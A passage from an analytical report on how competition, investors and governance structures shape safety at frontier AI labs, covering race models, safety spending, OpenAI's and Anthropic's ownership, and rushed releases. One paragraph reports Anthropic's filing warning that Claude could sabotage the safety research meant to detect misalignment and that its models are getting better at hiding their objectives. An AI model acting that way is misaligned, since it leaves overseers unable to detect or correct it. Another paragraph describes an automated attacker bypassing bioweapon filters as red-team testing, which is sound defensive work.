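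Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which more teams make a race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting safety, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. These conditions probably don't describe frontier labs well, because the labs know a lot about each other from published models and test results.

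None of this settles how many labs there should be. A few large labs would have more power over prices and politics, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics fear government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

### Where investors would enter

None of these models includes investors or lenders. Their formulas suggest several ways funding could change a race, but the links described here are this report's interpretation, not findings from the original papers.

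Investors who require a high return raise a lab's discount rate, so it has to put less weight on later years. In Fudenberg and Koh's constant-hazard case this makes no difference, because the discount rate cancels out. If the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, most of the danger lies in the future, and a higher discount rate favors racing. In Gan's formula, raising the required return from 3% to 12% a year raises the common rule's threshold from 0.25% to 1% a month, but raises a racing lab's threshold only from 8.3% to 10.5%. Impatient investors would therefore weaken a rule agreed among labs proportionally more than they would speed up an existing race. A boom in which investors accept lower returns should make labs more patient, so a bubble could help safety in this respect.

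In Gan's model, labs' choices depend on the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. If investors double the value of every lab and of the prize, those choices don't change, because a catastrophe would also destroy twice as much. If the prize's share rises from 50% to 75%, labs devote as much compute to capability research as they can, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 81%. If it falls to 25%, the chance drops to 49%. A bubble that raised the value of all labs equally would therefore do less harm than a widespread belief that one lab will take nearly everything. Investors can also make that belief partly true by giving the leader cheaper money to buy more compute.

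Easily available funding could bring in more competitors, but startups such as Safe Superintelligence have raised far less than Anthropic spends on compute in a single quarter. They therefore aren't yet serious rivals in such a race. Investors may even have limited the number of labs at the frontier by concentrating so much money in OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) studies compute prices and safety subsidies. Labs need chips for both capability research and safety tests, so cheaper compute makes both more affordable, but a lab under pressure from rivals may use most of the savings to go faster. A discount only for safety work would give it a clearer reason to do more testing. Long contracts for chips have a similar effect to cheap compute, because once a lab has to pay for the chips anyway, another training run costs it little beyond the sales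 it could have made with those chips.

The models also assume that labs can afford to slow down. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Over the 69 months of the common rule, compute would grow almost 3,000-fold, while the labs used less than a thousandth of it to improve their AI models. Investors paying for better AI models might not finance that.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that paces still makes a profit, but a real lab may have signed contracts, as Anthropic has, that it can pay for only if it grows quickly. Suppose slower growth gives each firm in the earlier example a 3% chance of bankruptcy a year, and racing avoids that risk. Pacing is then worth 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.05 + 0.03), or 7.7 times current profit, the same as racing when the risk of disaster is 8% a year. The firms would therefore prefer to pace only if the risk of disaster exceeded 8%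 a year, instead of 5%.

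## Measurements of what labs spend on safety

In these models each lab picks a level of safety, but nobody can look up that level for a real lab. US accounting rules don't require companies to report safety spending separately, and analysts who went through the IPO filings of Anthropic and SpaceX reported no figure for it. Epoch AI divided the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese labs into research compute, compute for serving customers, staff and everything else. Safety work could fall under any of these categories.

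Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that these disclosures describe effort rather than results. Outsiders who want numbers must rely on partial measures, such as staff counts and days of testing.

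### Safety staff

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) estimates that the leading labs have 373 safety staff, or 3.4% of their workforce, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

Estimates of how many people work on safety depend heavily on whom one counts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found only about 600 people doing technical safety research full-time at all the companies and nonprofits it covered. It estimated some labs' numbers from their published research and acknowledged that its figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be too low. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* names six teams that work on such risks, including Security and Trust & Safety, and also mentions specialists outside those teams. Counting only Anthropic's alignment and interpretability researchers, who study models' goals and internal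 workings, would give a much smaller number than counting everyone there who works on these risks.

Headcounts also don't measure how much compute researchers have, and a team of fifty that can't get compute may achieve less than a team of ten that can.

### Compute, and OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. The promise didn't cover compute that OpenAI acquired later, so it was less generous than it sounded. If a lab's compute triples every year, 20% of what it had in 2023 is less than 1% of what it has in 2026.

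The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also criticized OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and went to work for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to 20%.

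That August, Altman described the pledge as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. That wording would let OpenAI count work it would have done anyway, such as building filters against misuse. Altman didn't say how much compute safety work had used.

Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems did themselves used about 12%, so staff counts leave out a growing part of the work.

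Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter. At the rate of the first half of the year, about $2.6 billion of that would have gone to serving customers. If all the rest went to research, 6% of it is roughly $440 million, not counting salaries. That is a large sum for safety research, and more than three times what Anthropic raised in its first funding round.

However, the estimate covers a single week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says labs should publicly report how they allocate compute, and promises that outside evaluators will check such figures. The figures will be hard to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every job their chips run and classify it by purpose. They think a basic version would be too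 easy to cheat, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Even that is a large error for a category as small as safety.

### Published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, through the end of 2025. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and each estimate was rounded to yes or no. The share of safety research fell sharply at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI, and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

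The result for Anthropic is surprising, but it may reflect changes in what the company publishes more than changes in its research. Anthropic had few products to write about in 2021 and many by 2025, so the safety share of its publications could fall even if no researcher changed jobs. The analysis also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project. DeepMind's index lists papers of every kind, while the other two labs choose what to put on their blogs, so their safety shares aren't comparable with DeepMind's.

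Labs also have good reason to publish safety research more readily than other work, because it attracts recruits and usually reveals fewer commercial secrets. Safety research's share of publications could therefore be much higher than its share of the research budget.

### Days of testing before release

OpenAI said it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of its training and its release in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Some testers were due to get less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released that month. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter testing to pressure to keep up with competitors.

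OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times also reported that testers often worked on an earlier version of a model than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical".

Other evidence from 2025 is less alarming. The evaluator METR had about three weeks with o3 before its release and about four with GPT-5 that August. Both periods are far shorter than six months, but METR was one of several testers, and the length of its access doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had to test the models.

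OpenAI's point about automation is fair. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with people who had earned rewards for getting past the filters that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks to months, so a lab with such a tool could test more in two days than it used to in a month.

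But this works only when the lab already knows what it is looking for. Someone has to notice a new kind of danger before anyone can automate a test for it, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that noticing it can take months. A lab that uses automation to shorten the whole testing period leaves less time to notice new dangers.

Counting days of testing also leaves out delays earlier in development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay could cost Anthropic more than its whole safety payroll for the period, but it wouldn't appear in a count of staff, papers or test days.

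### Outside scores

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most widely reported attempt to combine such evidence, came out in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3 from public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 is an A.

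| Company | Overall | Previous edition (December 2025) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D− | F |
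| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F |

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing dangerous abilities and responding to what it finds. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control or kill everyone. The panel also criticized the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI.

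Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points.

The index also doesn't measure spending. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that a score doesn't certify that a company's models behave safely in use. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a lab that did excellent safety work in secret would score badly. Some of the evidence comes from the companies. For example, Anthropic's published answers to the previous survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025) cover topics such as its whistleblowing policy and how it monitors models after release. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it isn't neutral. That is a reason to be careful with the low grades across the board, but it doesn't explain why xAI did so much worse than Anthropic.

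According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI, another organization that grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because Anthropic had replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones. SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later. Both this score and the index mostly assess what companies promise and disclose, so a lab could double its safety budget without scoring higher on either.

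### Safety work that also improves the product

All of these measures require someone to decide what counts as safety, and much of the work serves both safety and commercial purposes. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI from people's judgments of its behavior, partly as research into making AI do what people want. The same approach later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Businesses also pay for models that resist manipulation and don't delete company files.

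Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute. It uses 4 on work that only makes a catastrophe less likely, 12 on work that makes models both safer and more useful, and 84 on work that only makes them more capable. The lab could honestly report that safety gets 4% or 16%, depending on whether it counts the second category. If investors then press for faster growth, it might cut the first category to 2 units and raise the second to 14. Counting both, it would still report 16%, although it had halved the work that customers don't pay for. Trout expects competition to make labs neglect that work, and no lab publishes a figure for it.

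Safety work can also help a lab recruit. After the departures from OpenAI in 2024, Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of the company was helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. A lab that needs scarce experts therefore has a financial reason to fund safety teams, at least those whose work outsiders can see.

### Whether funding explains the differences

A lab can spend more on safety even as safety's share of the total falls. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research compute at $4.1 billion in 2025. Anthropic hasn't published how much of that went to safety, so this example uses 20%, the share OpenAI had promised. The next table compares the resulting figure with the rough estimate for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four to cover a full year.

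| | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $29 billion |
| Safety's share | 20% (assumed) | 6% |
| Safety compute | $0.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| All other research compute | $3.3 billion | $27 billion |

Spending on safety compute more than doubles in this example, while its share falls by more than two-thirds. Some of the increase in both rows would reflect the high prices Anthropic paid for chips that summer. Such a fall is easy to miss at a fast-growing lab. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year, so the company could halve safety's share every year and still double its spending on safety.

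Whether this counts as more safety depends on the kind of work. If researchers find a method that makes every later model safer, the total matters most. But if each new ability needs its own tests and safeguards, safety work has to keep pace with the rest of the research, and the falling share is a bad sign. Labs do both kinds of work, so both the total and the share matter.

Comparing labs doesn't settle whether money makes them safer either. The three labs with the highest grades all have a lot of money, and DeepSeek and Mistral, at the bottom, have much less. But Meta is far richer than Anthropic and got a D+. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition after SpaceX bought it, even though its new parent could raise tens of billions of dollars.

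The founders' beliefs explain these differences at least as well. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders, by contrast, consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Giving each company the other's funding would probably not reverse their grades.

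Following one lab as its funding changes would be more informative. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* does this for Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic kept the promise while its valuation rose from $4 billion to $183 billion, and dropped it when the valuation reached $380 billion. The article rightly doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change. Anthropic's valuation rose at nearly every funding round, so almost any change it made in those years came at a higher valuation than before. Its rivals and its models were also becoming more capable. The Future of Life Institute's grades don't show the same decline. Anthropic got a C+ both before and after its valuation climbed from $380 billion to $965 billion.

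The shorter testing at OpenAI is better evidence of pressure, because people involved gave competition as the reason. But it doesn't fit the idea that labs cut safety when they run out of money. Less than two weeks before the Financial Times published its report, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round, the largest by a private technology company at the time.

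## Case studies of ownership: what investors were promised and who can overrule them

SoftBank, the Japanese investment firm that led the $40 billion round, could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't change its legal structure by the end of 2025. SoftBank had no votes to force the change, but it could put pressure on OpenAI by withholding money.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control of it and investors accepted a limit on their returns, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it might never make a profit and that they should think of the money "in the spirit of a donation".

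OpenAI's leaders thought that AI able to do most human work might earn more than any company in history, and they wanted most of that money to go to the public. A cap on returns can also make investors less keen on gambles. Suppose an investor whose returns are capped at $100 billion can choose between a cautious plan that returns $80 billion for certain and a reckless one with an even chance of $300 billion or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan would return $150 billion on average and the investor would prefer it, but the cap reduces that average to $50 billion. If all the payoffs were a hundredth as large, the cap would make no difference, so it discourages recklessness only in a company that is already enormously successful.

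The cap was also negotiable. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would become about 620 times after ten years.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no legal power to reverse the decision and learned of it only minutes before the public did.

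Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the dismissal had put that sale in doubt. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

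The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees also had reasons besides money to object, since many were loyal to Altman and the board barely explained its decision. Still, the directors had the legal right to fire him and couldn't keep him out, because the company was worth little without its staff and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

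### What the attorneys general required

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly demand their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. That December it proposed to give the nonprofit shares in the business but end its control. A charity's assets have to serve its charitable purpose, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring on October 28.

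The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

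Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the caps would have given investors and staff the first $1 trillion of value and the nonprofit the rest. If OpenAI ends up worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and gets $130 billion under the new ones. At $30 trillion, it would have received $29 trillion and now gets $7.8 trillion, ignoring the extra shares and any dilution. The new deal is worse for the nonprofit if OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion, and the loss is largest in the extreme outcome that the cap was meant for.

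In return for not opposing the restructuring, the attorneys general obtained several commitments:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk limits would allow.
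- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

The second commitment goes further than anything in ordinary public benefit corporation law. Its main weakness is that the company and the Foundation had almost the same directors when the deal took effect, and directors who approve a product launch at the company are unlikely to vote at the Foundation to remove themselves over it. Only Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

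Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable mission. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict removed a threat to the new structure, but it didn't settle whether the attorneys general will enforce their conditions. The conditions could also change. One observer quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was lowering the price of an IPO. OpenAI has since postponed its IPO to 2027, so it may not have faced that pressure yet.

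### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic separated votes from money by creating five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly suppliers such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
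| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust chooses the other four. The founders' share outvotes everyone else in the general vote, so people who buy shares on the stock exchange can't elect any directors, as Anthropic warns in the filing. Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, but neither has a general vote.

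Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders decide how to cast the Class F vote. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' control ends when fewer than three of them have belonged to their joint company for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without weakening that control. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company.

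The trust, the more unusual part, is a body of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its four current members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees themselves. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which is fair, since none of them made a career in AI safety.

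The filing gives Anthropic's trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company by giving advice and choosing directors. The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the trustees object, they have to act through the directors they elected.

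In practice, the trust hasn't always had a majority on the board. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive normally had the deciding vote in a tie, so Amodei could have won any vote that split the board between those two groups. The trustees left the seat empty for at least four months, which suggests they weren't expecting a dispute with management.

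### Who can overrule the trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers described a safeguard that would let shareholders act against the trustees with a supermajority, a vote well above half. The required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could still end the arrangement.

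Critics complained that outsiders couldn't judge how strong this safeguard was. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Under the company charter in force in early October 2026, nobody could override the trust, and converting its special share into ordinary ones required the trust's consent. But loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

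After reading the IPO filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably act through their Class E shares, which exist to protect certain parts of the structure. It is less clear how large a majority of employees the founders need. If outside investors need a supermajority of the general vote to overrule the trust, they can no longer do so by themselves, because the founders alone have enough votes to block them.

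The IPO has therefore probably made the trust safer from investors but not from management. The exact threshold for employees may matter less than it seems, because over 90% of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, which would have been enough under almost any voting rule. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than OpenAI's did, and some might side with the trustees. But they own shares and work for the founders, and most have probably never met a trustee.

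### What Anthropic tells investors about its mission

Anthropic states on the cover of its filing that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It doesn't promise to put that purpose first. OpenAI's directors formally have a stricter duty in safety decisions, because they must leave profit out of them.

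The filing also contains warnings that are unusual for a company. Anthropic says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that some of its own people share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warns that AI systems could cause large-scale harm without human involvement. Claude writes much of the company's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage the work meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

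These warnings protect Anthropic legally, since shareholders who lose money can't easily complain that they weren't warned of the danger, but they don't commit the company to do anything about it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic describes safety and capability as "mutually reinforcing", which gives investors little idea of what it would sacrifice if the two conflicted. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't pace its development alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. A month later, Amodei announced the six-week training delay without waiting for rivals, so Anthropic's managers evidently have more freedom than the filing's cautious wording suggests.

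### Labs without a separate guardian

xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. It now belongs to SpaceX, an ordinary company in which Musk holds most of the votes. No independent trust or foundation chooses any of SpaceX's directors.

DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014, but Google never named the board's members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks without granting one. Google DeepMind now answers to Alphabet's management, and two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

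Anthropic's founder share is fairly conventional, since outside shareholders can't outvote the founders at Alphabet, SpaceX or Meta either. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Founder control protects whatever the founders care about. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F, even though Musk has more than enough votes to make the lab as cautious as he wants.

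### Whether the barriers change decisions

The case for these structures is that managers need room to turn down profitable risks. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders. An activist investor who is unhappy that a model came out late can't buy up shares and replace the board. Public benefit status also makes it harder to sue directors for accepting lower profits. Investors don't seem to demand much compensation for losing their votes. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over the three years after their IPOs, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Part of that gap must exist because the best companies have the bargaining power to insist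 on such terms.

Anthropic has used this freedom at least once, when it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could drive away customers.

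The refusal was a real sacrifice, but it is poor evidence that the ownership structure worked, because neither the trust nor the founders' votes had to overcome anyone's objections. Amodei and the other founders wanted to refuse, and investors more than doubled Anthropic's valuation over the next three months.

The opposing argument is that the legal status of a public benefit corporation adds less than its name implies. Delaware lets the directors put the company's purpose ahead of profit, but gives the public no way to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a person harmed by Claude who owns no shares can't. In a listed company, those suing need shares worth at least $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, $2 million is about 22,500 shares. Even an eligible shareholder would probably lose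 if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that some sensible person might have made. Ordinary companies also have wide freedom already to turn down risky business for the sake of long-term value. Courts have had little chance to apply the law on public benefit corporations to a company this large. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to become the most valuable public benefit corporation.

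The people with votes also have money at stake. At the IPO price, each of the seven founders holds shares worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive to protect the share price. A 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper, but only $400 million of what they plan to keep. Yet a founder who wants to donate $16 billion may care about the share price as much as one who wants to spend it. The same applies to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of the company. Employees each have fewer shares but would lose money just as directly if the price fell.

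Suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic without votes. Zinner points out that their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment, though he has no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to influence the company. The same need for capital led OpenAI to remove its cap on investors' returns. Investors couldn't vote to remove the cap, so they made later funding depend on a restructuring. Anthropic has more cash than OpenAI had then, but its compute bills are also far larger.

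The second argument seems stronger the sooner a lab needs new money. The attorneys general did preserve the nonprofit's control of OpenAI against its investors' wishes, but they could do so because they had their own legal authority and needed nothing from the company. Anthropic's trustees are also financially independent, which makes them a better check than the founders' votes, although the trustees are easier to remove.

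A convincing success would be an independent body prevailing over a lab's managers or investors on a decision that cost the lab a lot of money. At OpenAI, the safety committee might stop a launch that Altman wanted. At Anthropic, the trust might replace a director over the founders' objections and survive any attempt to overrule it. A lack of public fights doesn't prove that a structure is useless, because such disputes usually happen in private and a board known to have a veto may never need to use it. Labs could make these structures easier to judge by publishing the full rules for overruling them and, after a delay, the minutes of their release reviews.

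## Case studies of decisions: releases, safety promises and delays

Labs don't publish minutes of their release reviews, so outsiders have to infer the influence of money and rivals from the decisions themselves, leaks, and the reasons managers give. In 2025 and early 2026, several labs loosened a safety promise or hurried a release while rivals were close behind. Later in 2026, Anthropic accepted delays that probably cost it sales.

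### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

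The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI protect fewer people. But every lab can reason this way. Suppose a reckless lab's model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 3%. If five other labs then loosen their safeguards and each adds 0.2 percentage points, the chance rises to 4%, even though each of the five can fairly call its own contribution small.

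The clause is explicitly about competition, and OpenAI published it four days after the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing times under competitive pressure. But Anthropic's policy already had a footnote allowing it to lower its safeguards in a similar situation, and Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted them. OpenAI may have just written down what any lab would do. Adding the clause didn't itself lower any safeguard, and OpenAI must announce publicly if it uses the exception.

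### The "code red" and other hurried releases

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, to excellent reviews. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, four weeks after GPT-5.1. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives had overruled them.

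Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the company had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason it came out that week. The first claim is surely true, because nobody trains a frontier model from scratch in ten days. But the Journal's account suggests that competition affected the release date. The account is weaker evidence about safety, because the employees reportedly wanted a better product, not more safety tests, and OpenAI published safety results for the model on the day of its release.

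The code red also postponed OpenAI's plans for advertising, which would have brought in money. This suggests that OpenAI was less worried about running short of cash than about losing users to Google, although a lab that loses users will also find it harder to raise money later.

Google has also hurried releases, though it doesn't need outside investors. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a lab normally reports its safety tests, and published one about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, one of its product leaders, told TechCrunch that the faster launches were part of an effort to keep up with the industry. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later. Google is the richest lab and xAI is one of the most dependent on investors, yet they behaved in much the same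 way, which suggests that rivalry explains the haste better than funding does.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contained the best-known promise by a lab to stop if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that unilateral promise in a new version in February 2026.

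| | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would stop | If its safeguards couldn't keep the risk of catastrophe "below acceptable levels" | If it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, it will "delay" development |
| How rivals affect its duties | It might lower its safeguards if a rival had already passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones | It promises to match or exceed rivals' safety efforts, and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry |
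| What it publishes | Key information about its tests and safeguards | Regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals |

Suppose Anthropic and a rival have equally capable models, and Anthropic thinks its next model carries a serious risk of catastrophe that its safeguards can't yet handle. The old policy required Anthropic to stop, but the new one lets it continue because it isn't ahead. The duty to delay therefore doesn't apply in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

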